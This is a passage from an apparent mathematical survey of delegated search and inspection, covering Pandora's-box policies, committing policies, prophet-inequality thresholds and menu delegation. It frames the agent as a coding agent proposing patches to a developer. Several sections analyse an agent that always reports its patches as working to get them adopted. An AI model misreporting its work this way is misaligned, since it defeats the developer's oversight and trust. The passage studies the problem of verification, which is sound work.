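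The two-phase theorem also limits how hard the general problem can be. Given a proposed list, a computer can quickly calculate the thresholds and expected payoff, and so confirm that the policy earns at least a stated amount. Problems with this property belong to the class NP. Optional inspection is therefore *NP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. Earlier work had not ruled out that it was harder still. *Combinatorial Markov Search* (2025) extends the hardness result to a broader model of search.

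### Coming as close as desired

Beyhaghi and Cai, and separately Fu and colleagues, found methods that avoid the hardness result if the developer can accept slightly less than the best payoff. The developer can choose any margin. With a margin of 1%, for example, the methods find a policy that earns at least 99% of the best payoff. For a fixed margin, the running time grows polynomially with the number of options, but it can grow very steeply as the margin shrinks. Computer scientists call such a method a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, or PTAS.

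Both schemes simplify the problem enough for a computer to search it systematically. Beyhaghi and Cai try each option as the reserved one and consider only thresholds that are multiples of a small fraction of the best payoff, since small changes in a threshold reduce the payoff only slightly. They also group the values the search might find into a limited number of levels.

Rounding the values is difficult because a small error in an option's value can be large compared with its value minus its inspection cost. Beyhaghi and Cai avoid this by building the costs into the values first, much as the capped-value proof does. Ignoring rare but very large prizes could also lose much of the payoff. Fu and colleagues handle these by rounding up large values only after the search has found them, leaving the prizes in closed options unchanged.

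### Simple policies and their guarantees

A developer may prefer a policy that is easier to compute and explain than the optimal one. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg first consider two such policies. One follows Weitzman's rule and never adopts an option without inspecting it. The other accepts the option with the highest mean without inspecting anything. The better of the two always earns at least half as much as the optimal policy. This is because the optimal policy's payoff has two parts, which are its earnings from inspected options minus all inspection costs, and its earnings from options accepted unchecked. Weitzman's rule earns at least the first part, and the highest mean is at least the second. In the running example the two policies earn 75.75 and 60, so the better one earns 97% of the optimal 78.

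Beyhaghi and Kleinberg improve the guarantee with *committing policies*. Before the search starts, the developer labels each option either "never inspect" or "never accept unchecked", and keeps to the labels. An option that the developer will never inspect is equivalent to a sure alternative worth its mean, so Weitzman's rule gives the best policy for any set of labels. Only the best of these sure alternatives matters, so the developer needs at most one "never inspect" label. With n options there are only n + 1 policies to compare, which makes four in the running example.

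| Option never inspected | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 75.75 |
| A | 64.5 |
| B | 78 |
| C | 67.5 |

Here the best committing policy is also the best policy overall. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg prove that the best committing policy always earns at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%. They replace each option with a pair: the original, which must now be inspected before it is accepted, and a substitute that is free to open and always worth the original's mean value. The developer may open only one of each pair. This turns optional inspection into obligatory inspection with an extra constraint. Existing theorems for such problems limit how much the developer can gain by adapting choices to inspection results.

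They also proved a guarantee of 80% for two options and conjectured that it might hold for any number. Guha and colleagues had in fact already proved it for options with finitely many possible values, and Beyhaghi and Cai later extended it to all distributions. The 2008 argument is short. It starts from an optimal policy that only ever accepts one particular option unchecked. Let μ be that option's mean, c its inspection cost, and q the probability that the policy accepts it unchecked. Let OPT be the optimal payoff and G the payoff of the best committing policy. There are three ways to obtain a committing policy:

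- Inspect the option whenever the optimal policy would have accepted it unchecked. This loses at most qc, so G ≥ OPT − qc.
- Never inspect the option. This loses at most μ − c in the cases where the optimal policy would have inspected it, so G ≥ OPT − (1 − q)(μ − c).
- Accept the option at once, so G ≥ μ.

Multiplying the first inequality by 1 − q and the second by q, then adding them, cancels the inspection cost and gives G ≥ OPT − q(1 − q)μ. Since μ is at most G and q(1 − q) is at most ¼, OPT is at most 1.25 × G, so the best committing policy achieves at least 80% of the optimum.

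No better guarantee is possible for these policies. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, and costs 50 to inspect. A second is worth 100 or 0 with equal chance and costs almost nothing to inspect. The developer should inspect the second option first. If it is worth 0, the developer should accept the first option unchecked, which earns 100 on average. If it is worth 100, the developer should inspect the first option and take the second if the first is worthless, which earns about 150 on average after the inspection cost. Overall, the developer earns about 125 on average. Under any committing policy, the developer earns at most about 100 on average, because they must decide how to treat the first option before learning what the second is worth.

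Typical losses may be much smaller. Guha and colleagues constructed a three-channel case in which the best policy sometimes tests its backup channel, which no committing policy can do. They describe it as one of the few cases where they saw any loss, and the loss was 0.1%.

### Choosing the labels by chance

Comparing n + 1 policies is easy when the developer will adopt one option. It becomes impractical when the developer must choose a set of options that work together, because it may be best to label several of them "never inspect". Scully and Doval avoid the comparison with *local hedging*, which assigns each label at random. The probability for each option depends only on that option's mean, reservation value and inspection cost. The developer then uses a policy designed for obligatory inspection.

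Their main results concern minimising costs, where each option has a hidden price and the developer must buy one. The reservation price r is the counterpart of the reservation value. If r is below the mean price μ, local hedging requires inspection with probability

p = (μ − r) / (μ − r + cr/μ).

Suppose a supplier is equally likely to charge 50 or 150, and a quote costs 10. The mean price is 100 and the reservation price is 70, so the developer should require a quote with probability 30/37, or about 81%. If every supplier is like this one, the expected total cost is at most about 8% above the optimum. For any mixture of suppliers with non-negative prices, it is at most one third above the optimum.

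To prove this without computing the optimal policy, Scully and Doval compare local hedging with a bound that uses both of an option's limits. In terms of values instead of prices, the bound replaces any capped value below the backup value with the backup value. An option that is never worth inspecting counts as its mean. No policy can earn more than the expected value of the largest adjusted value. In the running example, A counts as 80 or 20, B as 60, and C as 150 or 5.6. The expected value of the largest is 78, so the developer cannot do better.

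The bound is not always achievable. For the solid and coin-flip schools with a fallback of 0, the bound is 2.6875, but the best policy earns 2.625. Scully and Doval explain that reaching the bound could require a searcher to inspect an option and later accept it without having inspected it.

Local hedging gave the first guarantees for optional inspection when the decision-maker must select a whole set, such as the cheapest collection of links that connects a network. When the aim is to maximise value, as in the running example, an option's reservation value can be very large compared with its mean and inspection cost, and the guarantee falls to one half. Scully and Doval report that a follow-up in 2024 raised this to 0.582 for a broad class of selection problems. For a developer choosing a single option, the best committing policy still has a stronger guarantee of 0.8.

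## How much is lost if the agent chooses the proposal but cannot misstate its value?

In the search problems so far, the developer knew which options existed and decided which to inspect. Now only the agent knows which options exist, and it proposes one. The developer can judge that proposal but cannot tell what the agent passed over. Suppose the developer sees the proposal's true value at no cost, so the agent can do harm only by proposing the wrong option.

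The agent's preferences can be any regular tendency to favour some options over others, so the theory covers an agent that always proposes the shortest patch as well as one with aims of its own. The developer does not pay for good proposals and can influence the choice only by announcing in advance which proposals they will accept.

### Rules without payments

*Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a reading list by Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), begins with the economist Bengt Holmström's work from the late 1970s and 1984. In his model, a principal must choose a point on a scale, such as the size of a budget, and the best point depends on circumstances only the agent observes. The principal permits some points, usually a range, and the agent picks its favourite.

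Suppose a job's ideal budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 hours of computing time. The agent knows what the job needs but always wants 20 hours more. If the developer's loss is the square of the error, the developer should let the agent choose any budget up to 80 hours. The agent then asks for 80 when the job needs between 60 and 100 hours, and the average need in that range is 80. If the agent wanted only 10 extra hours, the best cap would be 90. Holmström showed more generally that an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get a wider range, which economists later named the *ally principle*. Later work found that the best permitted set can have gaps in it, and that the ally principle can then fail.

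In Holmström's model, every point on the scale is always available. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, instead studied a principal who does not know which projects the agent could have proposed. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in the working version of the paper, explain that they started from merger policy. Suppose a regulator cares about the sum of company profits and consumer benefits. One possible merger would raise profits by 10 and reduce consumer benefits by 4, and another would raise profits by 5 and consumer benefits by 4. The second has the higher total, 9 rather than 6, but if the regulator approves every merger with a positive total, the companies will propose the first. If the regulator approves only mergers that do not hurt consumers, they will propose the second. The drawback of this stricter rule is that it blocks the first merger even when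 the companies have no other.

Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the best rule excludes some projects that the principal would gain from. The principal loses almost nothing by refusing a project that is barely worthwhile, and the refusal sometimes leads the agent to propose a much better one. If the principal can see how much the agent gains from each project, the principal should also be stricter about those that the agent gains more from.

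In one of their examples, a project's value to the principal ranges from −1 to 1 and is unrelated to the agent's gain. If the agent has two projects to choose from on average, the principal should require a value of at least 1/3 from the projects the agent likes most. With twelve projects on average, that minimum rises to 3/4. The minimum stays at 0 for a project that gives the agent nothing.

### One proposal is enough

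Armstrong and Vickers looked for the best rule, which depends on the details of the agent's preferences. Kleinberg and Kleinberg asked how much a developer could lose by using a simple one. In their main model, the agent sees n options with independent values. Each option is worth X to the developer and Y to the agent, and an option's X and Y may be related in any way. The developer knows the distribution of X but may know nothing about Y.

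The developer announces a set of acceptable proposals, and the agent proposes one option. The developer sees its value and adopts it if it is in the set. Otherwise the developer keeps the status quo, worth 0. The benchmark is the expected value of the best of the n options, which the developer would get by seeing them all and choosing.

A developer might hope to do better with a more elaborate procedure, such as asking for a ranking or a series of answers before deciding. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that this gains nothing:

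1. Take any procedure that turns the agent's messages into a decision, and assume that the agent sends whichever messages serve it best. List every outcome, meaning an option together with its value, that the developer might end up adopting.
2. Replace the procedure with a simple rule. The agent proposes one option, and the developer accepts it if it is on the list.
3. The agent can still obtain what it obtained before, by proposing it. It cannot obtain anything it likes better. If it has another option on the list, it could already have secured that option by sending the messages that led to it.

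The developer therefore adopts the same option as before in every case.

The argument assumes that the developer can verify only the option they adopt. Armstrong and Vickers point out that a principal who knows that exactly two projects exist, and can check both for free, can demand to see both and take the better one. This fails if the principal does not know how many projects there are, or if the agent can invent a poor second project to meet the demand.

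The proof also leaves out rules that accept some proposals only with some probability, and these can do better. Suppose an agent has two projects. Each is equally likely to be good (worth 1 to the principal and 0.5 to the agent) or poor (worth 0.1 to the principal and 0.9 to the agent). Accepting only good projects earns the principal 0.75 on average. If the principal also accepts poor ones half the time, the agent still proposes a good project when it has one, because 0.5 is more than the 0.45 it would expect from proposing a poor one. The principal then earns 0.7625 on average. Armstrong and Vickers doubt that a principal could commit to such a rule in practice.

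### The agent's preferences as an order of arrival

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee comes from a problem about gambling. A gambler sees random prizes one at a time and must take each at once or lose it. A prophet who foresees all the prizes takes the largest. A *prophet inequality* gives the fraction of the prophet's average winnings that the gambler can secure. Ester Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that the gambler can secure half by taking the first prize that passes a single, well-chosen threshold.

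If the developer announces a threshold, the agent proposes its favourite among the options that pass it. A gambler who takes the first prize to pass the same threshold would end up with the same option if the prizes arrived in the agent's order of preference. For example, if the agent prefers A, then C, then B, the developer is like a gambler who sees A first, then C, then B.

The developer never sees this line and does not need to. The line may even change with the values, since the agent's preferences may depend on how much each option is worth to the developer. The developer then faces the same difficulty as a gambler whose opponent looks at all the prizes and arranges them in the worst order. The half guarantee still holds because its proof works for any order.

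### Why a median threshold secures half

Let t be the threshold and p the probability that at least one option passes it. Let S be the sum, over all the options, of the expected amount by which each exceeds the threshold:

S = E[(X₁ − t)⁺] + … + E[(Xₙ − t)⁺].

The best option is worth at most t plus the sum of all the options' excesses over t, so the benchmark is at most t + S.

The developer's payoff also has two parts. With probability p, some option passes, and the developer receives at least t. The developer also receives the excess of the adopted option. To find a lower limit for this second part, take any one option. With probability at least 1 − p, none of the others passes. Since the values are independent, this tells us nothing about the value of the option itself. If it passes when no other does, the agent has to propose it, however little the agent likes it, and the developer receives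 its whole excess. Adding up over the options gives

expected payoff ≥ p·t + (1 − p)·S.

If p is one half, the right side is half of t + S, which is at least half the benchmark. The developer should therefore set the threshold at the median of the best option's value.

In the running example, the best of A, B and C is worth 200 with probability 0.1, 100 with probability 0.45 and 60 with probability 0.45. Its median is 100. Its average, which is the benchmark, is 92, and half of that is 46.

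No threshold in this example makes p exactly one half. Accepting values of at least 100 gives p = 0.55, and accepting only values above 100 gives p = 0.1. For such cases, Kleinberg and Kleinberg consider a developer who chooses between the two rules at random, with odds that make the average p one half. This developer earns at least half the benchmark on average, so at least one of the rules must do so by itself, and here the first does. Only C can exceed 100, so S = 0.1 × 100 = 10, and by the formula the developer earns at least 0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 10 = 59.5 on average under the first rule, whatever the agent prefers.

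In *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation*, Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem with ties by choosing the threshold t so that it equals S. The payoff is then at least t for any p, and the benchmark is at most 2t. In the example, t is 50, and the expected excesses of A, B and C over it are 25, 10 and 15. The table compares both rules with accepting whatever the agent likes best.

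| Agent's order of preference | Accept anything | Accept 100 or more | Accept 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 60 | 87 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 65 | 92 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 65 | 74 |

The developer earns well over 46 in every row under both rules. Even an agent that always proposes the least valuable acceptable option leaves the developer with 60 under either rule. The lower threshold does better with most agents because B passes it, so the developer always ends up with something. The higher threshold does better only in the fourth row, where refusing B forces the agent to turn to C.

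The higher threshold also depends more on commitment, the developer's ability to keep to the announced rule. In 45% of cases no option reaches 100, and the developer gets nothing even though B would yield 60. The developer may therefore be tempted to accept B. If the agent in the fourth row expects this, it will propose B every time, and the developer's payoff will fall from 65 to 60.

Both thresholds depend on the number of options the agent considers and the odds for each, but not on the agent's preferences. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent has searched matters more than knowing how much it likes its own proposal.

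### When half is the limit

Suppose the agent has a safe option worth 100 and a long shot worth 10,000 with probability 1% and otherwise 0, and it always prefers the safe one. The better of the two outcomes is worth 199 on average. If the developer accepts the safe option, the agent always proposes it, and the developer gets 100. If the developer refuses it, only the long shot remains, which is also worth 100 on average. So even a developer who knows the agent's preferences can't get more than about 50.3% of the 199 benchmark. Kleinberg and Kleinberg construct a similar case in which every option has the same odds.

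Better guarantees require the agent's preferences to be unrelated to the developer's. Assume that the options all come from one continuous distribution, and that an option's value to the agent says nothing about its value to the developer. The agent's favourite among the passing options is then a typical one, so the developer receives the average passing value. Let s be the probability that a single option passes, and choose the threshold so that at least one passes with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This makes s slightly less than 1/n. The expected payoff is

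(1 − 1/e) × (t + E[(X − t)⁺]/s).

Dividing by s gives a larger result than multiplying by n, so the bracket exceeds t + S, which is at least the benchmark. The developer gets 63% of the benchmark without seeing how much the agent values its proposal.

If the developer can also see how much the agent likes a proposal, the guaranteed fraction rises towards 0.745 as the number of options grows. The developer demands more from proposals that the agent likes more, just as a gambler should be choosier about early prizes than late ones. The proven fraction is 0.745 × (1 − 6/n), where n is the number of options, so it improves on 63% only when the agent considers at least 40 options. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that neither 63% nor 0.745 can be raised under the assumptions used to prove it. The running example doesn't meet the conditions for either guarantee, because A, B and C have different odds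 and only a few possible values.

### When the agent proposes several options

A developer may also want to adopt several changes together. Abdi and colleagues prove that half is still achievable when the limits on combining options form a *matroid*, which includes rules such as "at most two changes" or "at most one change per module", although a threshold for each option may no longer be enough.

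In their example, the developer can adopt any two of three options. Two are safe and worth 1 each. The third is worth 12 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and the agent likes it least. If the developer accepts any pair, the agent proposes the two safe options, for a total of 2. If the developer accepts at most one safe option, the agent adds the risky one whenever it is worth 12, and the developer averages 4, compared with a best possible average of 4.75.

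This assumes the agent gains something from every option. If the agent gained nothing from the risky option, it would have no reason to include it.

Some limits, such as a cap on the total hours the changes take to install, do not form a matroid. For these, *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of just over 41%, up from about 11%. It also proves that no rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee as much as 48.2%.

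### Who pays for the search

So far the agent has examined a fixed number of options at no cost. In a second model, Kleinberg and Kleinberg let the agent decide which options to investigate. Both sides know the list of options and what each would be worth to the developer and to the agent if it works. An option that doesn't work is worth nothing to either. The agent pays a cost to find out whether an option works, and the developer's payoff falls by the same amount because the model treats search costs as waste that the developer also cares about.

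The developer now uses reservation values to decide which options are eligible. The agent then applies Weitzman's rule to those options for its own benefit. It ranks them by its own gain from success minus c/p, investigates in that order, and proposes the first option that works. The developer gets a good set of options, but the agent searches them in the wrong order for the developer.

The guarantee comes from the capped values in Weitzman's problem. The agent proposes any eligible option that it finds to work, so it never abandons a success after inspecting it. The developer's expected payoff therefore equals the expected capped value of the option adopted. The median argument applies to these capped values as it did to the values themselves, and guarantees the developer half of what it would earn by searching alone in the best order.

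If we treat the earlier inspection costs in the running example as search costs, the largest capped value has a mean of 75.75 and a median of 80. A and C are eligible because their reservation values are at least 80, but B is not. The developer earns 47.5 if the agent starts with A and 51 if it starts with C, both more than half of 75.75. An agent that gains 100 from either success starts with A, because c/p is 20 for A and 50 for C. An agent that gains less than 50 from C's success will not investigate C.

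If the agent can investigate only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32% of the best payoff under the same limit.

*Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) shows that the guarantee can disappear when values may follow any distribution. For example, 100 options might each cost both sides just under 1 to investigate. Each is worth 100 to the developer with probability 1%, and otherwise nothing. Each also gives the agent a small chance of a large gain, worth 1 on average and unrelated to the developer's value. The agent barely covers its costs even if the developer accepts everything. If the developer refuses worthless proposals, the agent loses 99% of its expected gain and stops searching. The developer therefore has to accept bad proposals to get any search at all, and earns less than 2% of what they could earn by searching alone.

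This cannot happen when each option works either for both sides or for neither, because the agent then loses nothing when the principal refuses failures. Armstrong and Vickers found a milder version of the same conflict, in which a principal may have to accept some slightly harmful projects to give the agent enough reason to look for good ones.

This problem disappears if the developer pays the whole search cost, roughly as it does when it pays for the agent's computing time. But an agent that searches for free may investigate every option that might suit it better, at the developer's expense. Bechtel and colleagues show that the developer is then not guaranteed any fixed fraction of what it would earn by searching alone. If the agent's searches cost half as much as the developer's own, however, a threshold rule guarantees the developer half of that amount.

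The developer can also decide in advance how to split the cost of each option with the agent. Where possible, the developer charges the agent just enough that the agent expects to break even on acceptable proposals, so it has no reason to depart from the order the developer wants. The table gives the guarantees for choosing a single option.

| Who pays for the search | Guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|
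| Nobody, and the number of options is fixed | 1/2 |
| Both sides, and each option works for both or neither | 1/2 |
| Both sides, with any values | None |
| The developer | None at full cost, 1/2 if the agent searches at half the cost |
| Both sides, with a split chosen by the developer | 1/8 |

The benchmark is the value of the best option in the first row and the developer's best payoff from searching alone in the others. The result in the last row requires the developer to know how much the agent stands to gain. With that knowledge, the developer can sometimes earn more by delegating than by searching alone. For example, if the developer and the agent have the same interests, the developer can leave the whole search cost to the agent.

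Every row assumes that the principal can check the agent's proposal for free and learn its true value. Bechtel and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and consider it natural where the principal can easily verify outcomes. Hajiaghayi and Shin add that the principal may discover a lie after adopting the option, and that this may damage the agent's reputation. They consider the assumption less realistic for one-off decisions and where verification is expensive. Hajiaghayi and colleagues drop it. In the running example, the threshold of 100 keeps out a failed A only because the developer can see, without paying the inspection cost of 10, that it is worth 0.

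## Why does the best inspect-or-accept policy fail when the agent can misreport?

In the earlier example, a patch is worth 100 if it works and −200 if it breaks something, fails 20% of the time, and costs 10 to inspect. Suppose the developer has noticed that patches the agent reports as working fail only 2% of the time. Inspection is worthwhile only when the failure rate is above 5%, so the developer should accept these patches unchecked, which earns 94 on average.

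Suppose the developer announces this policy to an agent that wants its patches adopted. The agent can get any patch adopted by reporting that it works, so it always reports that. The chance of failure after a favourable report returns to 20%. Accepting without inspection then earns 40, while inspecting would earn 70. The developer had measured the old reports correctly, but the new policy changed what the agent had reason to report.

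### The order of moves

Hajiaghayi and colleagues study this problem in a model that combines optional inspection with delegated choice. The options have independent, nonnegative values. The developer knows the odds and the inspection cost of each option, while the agent knows exactly what each option is worth to both of them.

1. The developer decides whether to consult the agent, which has a fixed *delegation cost*. Without the agent, the developer faces the optional-inspection problem.
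2. A developer who consults the agent announces in advance how they will respond to every possible message. A response can be any search policy, such as "adopt A", or "inspect C, and adopt A unchecked if C fails".
3. The agent looks at the true values and sends the message that leads to the outcome it likes best.
4. The developer carries out the announced response. The payoff is the value of the adopted option minus the costs of inspection and delegation.

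Inspections do not reduce the agent's payoff, and the agent can send any message regardless of the values. The developer does not know the agent's preferences, so Hajiaghayi and colleagues judge each policy by its average payoff under the agent preferences that are worst for that policy. They consider only policies without randomness, which leaves out random audits.

If inspection is free, the problem becomes delegation in which the developer can see a proposal's true value. If the delegation cost is prohibitive, it becomes optional inspection. Finding the best policy for optional inspection is NP-hard, so finding it for this more general problem is NP-hard too.

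### Why an unchecked report adds no information

Suppose some message leads the developer to adopt C without inspecting anything. An agent that likes C best sends that message whether C is worth 200 or 0, because it cannot get a better outcome. The developer then always adopts C and receives its average value, 20. What the developer promised to do after other messages makes no difference, because this agent never sends them.

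An honest agent would name the best of the three options, so a developer could accept its choice without inspecting anything and earn 92 on average. If the agent prefers C, it reports 200 for C every time, and a developer who accepts its choice earns 20 on average.

Trusting the agent only about B, whose value is certain, does not solve the problem. An agent that likes B best will ask for it every time, so the developer is guaranteed at most 60. The developer can earn 78, as before, by ignoring the agent and following the best optional-inspection policy. In this example, any policy that lets the agent obtain an option without any inspection guarantees less than not consulting the agent.

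A longer or more detailed report does not help if the agent could write the same report about a worthless option. A test log that only a working patch could produce would help, but reading it is a form of inspection.

### When inspection is too expensive, with or without the agent

Hajiaghayi and colleagues use several small constructions to show which simple policies fail. An example with 100 options, each worth 1 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, illustrates most of these constructions. The best option is worth 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634 on average, while adopting any one unchecked earns an average of 0.01.

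The table compares two policies when consulting the agent is free. In the first, the developer ignores the agent and uses the best optional-inspection policy. In the second, called a *single proposal with inspection*, the agent names one option or none, and the developer inspects the named option and adopts it only if it is worth 1.

| Cost of each inspection | Without the agent | Single proposal with inspection |
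|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| 0.005 | 0.319 | 0.631 |
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.621 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.317 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0 |

If each inspection costs 0.02, a developer working alone should not inspect anything, because an inspection has a 1% chance of finding a success worth 1 and so gains at most 0.01. The agent knows which options are successes. Since only a success will pass inspection, the agent has to name one to get anything adopted, whatever its preferences among the options. After subtracting the cost of one inspection, the developer earns at least 0.634 − 0.02 = 0.614, more than 60 times as much as without the agent. With more options and correspondingly rarer successes, this ratio grows without limit.

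The single proposal fails at the other end of the table, where an inspection costs as much as a success is worth. Hajiaghayi and colleagues give a starker example, in which each option is worth 1 or 0 with equal chance and costs 1 to inspect. A developer who inspects every proposal can never make a net gain, while one who adopts an option unchecked earns 0.5 on average.

The last row also shows that no policy can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value in hindsight, whereas a threshold guaranteed half when checking was free. If some message gets an option adopted without inspection, an agent that likes that option best will always send it, and the developer earns 0.01. If every adoption requires at least one inspection, inspection costs at least 1 and the option is worth at most 1, so the developer earns at most 0. Therefore no policy guarantees more than 0.01, while the best value in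 hindsight is 0.634.

The published proof of this result uses a lower inspection cost, about 0.628 here. That is too low because the agent can propose nothing when every option has failed, which saves the developer the inspection, and the proof omits this case. At that cost, a single proposal with inspection would earn about 0.236, or 37% of the value in hindsight. Raising the cost to 1 repairs the proof.

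Because the value in hindsight is unattainable, Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare policies with the best payoff that any policy could guarantee in their model. When consulting the agent is free, choosing between two simple policies secures a fixed fraction of that payoff.

The second column of payoffs depends on the agent staying silent when it has nothing good to propose. The agent gains nothing either way, so Hajiaghayi and colleagues assume it does what is better for the developer, perhaps to protect its reputation. If a coding agent always submitted something, the developer would have to inspect in the other 37% of cases too. At an inspection cost of 0.5, this would reduce the payoff from 0.317 to 0.134.

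Abdi and colleagues assume that the agent gains something from every option, because ties can matter even when checking is free. If the only option is worth nothing to the agent, and the agent breaks ties against the developer, it proposes nothing and no policy guarantees any positive fraction.

### What the other options can reveal

An agent's claim about an uninspected option can still be informative if the developer inspects other options. Suppose the agent names one of the 100 options from the earlier example. The developer inspects the other 99 and adopts the named option unchecked only if all 99 are worthless.

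If exactly one option is a success, the agent has to name it, because the developer would find the success and reject any other proposal. If there are two or more successes, the developer rejects every proposal. If there are none, the agent gets its favourite adopted and the developer receives nothing. The developer adopts a success with probability 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.37, without inspecting it. An option adopted under this policy has about a 50% chance of being a success, compared with 1% for each option before the agent names one.

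Checking a proposal this way takes 99 inspections to avoid one, but Hajiaghayi and colleagues use it to show why the methods for optional inspection do not carry over directly to settings with an agent. Without an agent, an option that the developer adopts unchecked contributes at most its mean, whereas here the unchecked options together contribute 37 times the mean of any one of them.

They also prove that the developer can't get this kind of information through cheaper inspections alone. Suppose a policy sometimes adopts an uninspected option after inspecting only options that are cheaper to inspect, or none at all. For some agent, all such adoptions together earn the developer no more than the highest mean among the options, before inspection costs. To learn more from the agent about an unchecked option, the developer must inspect another that costs at least as much to inspect, even though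 inspecting the first option directly would cost no more.

Suppose an agent prefers options with lower inspection costs. Suppose also that it can get option A adopted after the developer has inspected only options with lower inspection costs than A, but cannot get a lower-cost option adopted in the same way. The next step of the proof is to change only A's value.

- The same message still gets A adopted, because the developer never looks at A.
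- No cheaper option becomes available in this way. The developer would have to adopt it without inspecting A, which costs more to inspect, so the change in A's value could not have affected the decision.

Whether the developer adopts A in this way therefore does not depend on A's value, so A contributes only its mean value in those cases. In the running example, the developer might respond to praise for A by inspecting C, which is cheaper to inspect, and adopting A unchecked if C fails. An agent that likes A best will praise it every time, so the developer earns 60, the same as it would earn by following this plan without an agent.

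### If the developer knows the agent's preferences

These results assume the worst about the agent's preferences. An agent with known preferences can sometimes make credible claims even if nobody checks them. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) studies an expert who knows several quantities and wants to influence a listener's estimates of them. It shows that some informative communication is always possible if there are at least two quantities and the listener knows exactly how the expert values each combination of estimates.

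In one of their examples, a news network knows how serious two scandals are, each on a scale from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely. It wants the audience to think both are serious, but gains four times as much from raising the estimate for the first. Without any report, the audience estimates both at 0.5. The network can credibly choose between two messages. One moves the estimates to about 0.44 and 0.74, and the other to about 0.56 and 0.26. The network's payoff, four times the first estimate plus the second, is 2.5 in both cases, so it has no reason to lie.

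This balance would fail if the network actually gained five times as much from the first scandal and the audience did not know this, because the network would then send the second message whatever the truth. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that informative communication can survive a small chance that the expert has quite different preferences. But *The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk* (2014) finds that when the expert's preferences do not depend on the truth, only uninformative communication survives slight uncertainty about the expert's exact payoffs. If lying makes the expert slightly worse off, however, some informative communication can survive this uncertainty.

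A developer who adopts a single option is in a harder position than the network's audience. If the agent strictly prefers C regardless of its value to the developer, the developer can refuse C, but that alone does not make the agent's claims about A and B informative. The agent's choice between A and B is informative only if how much it likes them depends on their value to the developer.

### When the developer can only rule options out

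An agent may share some of the developer's interests while favouring certain options. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, study this case without inspection. The developer announces a menu of permitted options, and the agent picks one after seeing their values. The developer's payoff is the value of the chosen option, and the agent's payoff is that value plus a fixed *bias* for that option. The developer knows the biases but not the values.

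Their example is a firm that lets a specialist choose a piece of equipment. Both care about its quality, but only the firm pays for it, so the specialist's bias towards each option equals that option's price. The firm can limit the effect of this bias by setting a budget, even if it cannot judge quality.

Suppose the agent in the running example is biased only towards C. The table gives the developer's expected payoff for two menus with no inspections.

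| Agent's bias towards C | A, B and C permitted | Only A and B permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92 | 80 |
| 80 | 65 | 80 |
| 150 | 20 | 80 |

With a bias of 50, the agent prefers B to a failed C, so it always picks the best option for the developer. With a bias of 80, it prefers a failed C to B, and with a bias of 150, it always picks C. Excluding C then gives the developer 80, because the agent picks A when A works and B otherwise. This is more than the 60 that any menu can guarantee against an agent with unknown preferences, and slightly more than the 78 that the developer can earn by inspecting alone.

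A strong bias removes this advantage. Khodabakhsh and colleagues give an example almost the same as the 100 options above, except that each success is worth slightly less than 1. The agent's bias is 1 for the first option, 2 for the second and so on up to 100. These biases differ by more than the values can, so the agent always picks the permitted option with the highest bias. Every menu therefore earns about 0.01 on average, compared with 0.63 for the best option in hindsight.

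Khodabakhsh and colleagues therefore compare simple menus with the best menu. Finding the best one is NP-complete even if the options' values are independent. Like the proof for optional inspection, their proof starts from the Partition problem. It creates one option for each whole number in that problem. Each option has a rare outcome that hurts the developer and another that helps. As the developer permits more options, the harm grows in proportion to the sum of their numbers, while the benefit grows more and more slowly. The proof sets the odds so that the numbers in the best menu add up to exactly half of the total, if such a split exists.

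A much simpler rule is to permit every option whose bias is below some limit, like the firm's budget. With n options, there are at most n different limits to compare. If the values are independent, the best limit earns at least one third of what the best menu earns.

Let u be the highest bias on the best menu. The agent could always pick the option with that bias, so whatever it picks is worth at least u to it. If it picks an option with bias b, that option is therefore worth at least u − b to the developer. Let D be the average of u − b over the agent's picks, and let S be the rest of the developer's payoff, so the best menu earns the developer S + D.

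- *A limit of u earns at least S.* This limit permits everything on the best menu and perhaps more. The agent may switch to a new option, but only to one it likes at least as much. The new option's bias is at most u, so the switch costs the developer at most u − b, where b is the bias of the original pick.
- *A limit of u − D/2 earns at least D/2.* The danger is that an option missing from the best menu tempts the agent away. Because the values are independent, the proof can replace all such options with a single one of fixed value. If the agent values that option at u or more, then whatever it picks is worth at least u to it and has a bias of at most u − D/2, so the developer gets at least D/2. If the agent values it at less than u, it makes the same pick as on the best menu whenever the limit permits that pick. Those picks contribute at least D/2, because picks with a higher bias contribute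 less than D/2 to D.

The best menu's payoff is therefore at most the payoff from the first limit plus twice the payoff from the second, so the better of the two limits earns at least a third of the best menu's payoff. Khodabakhsh and colleagues also show that no rule of this kind can guarantee a larger fraction. In their worst case, the best menu leaves out two mediocre options that the agent finds slightly more attractive than some better ones. A limit on bias cannot exclude those two without also excluding valuable options.

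The guarantee can also fail if the agent has an alternative of uncertain value that the developer cannot forbid. In that case, even the best limit may earn only about 1/n of what the best menu earns, where n is the number of options. Khodabakhsh and colleagues show that losses this large arise only when the best menu depends on extremely large, extremely rare values.

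## What can the developer still guarantee against a misreporting agent?

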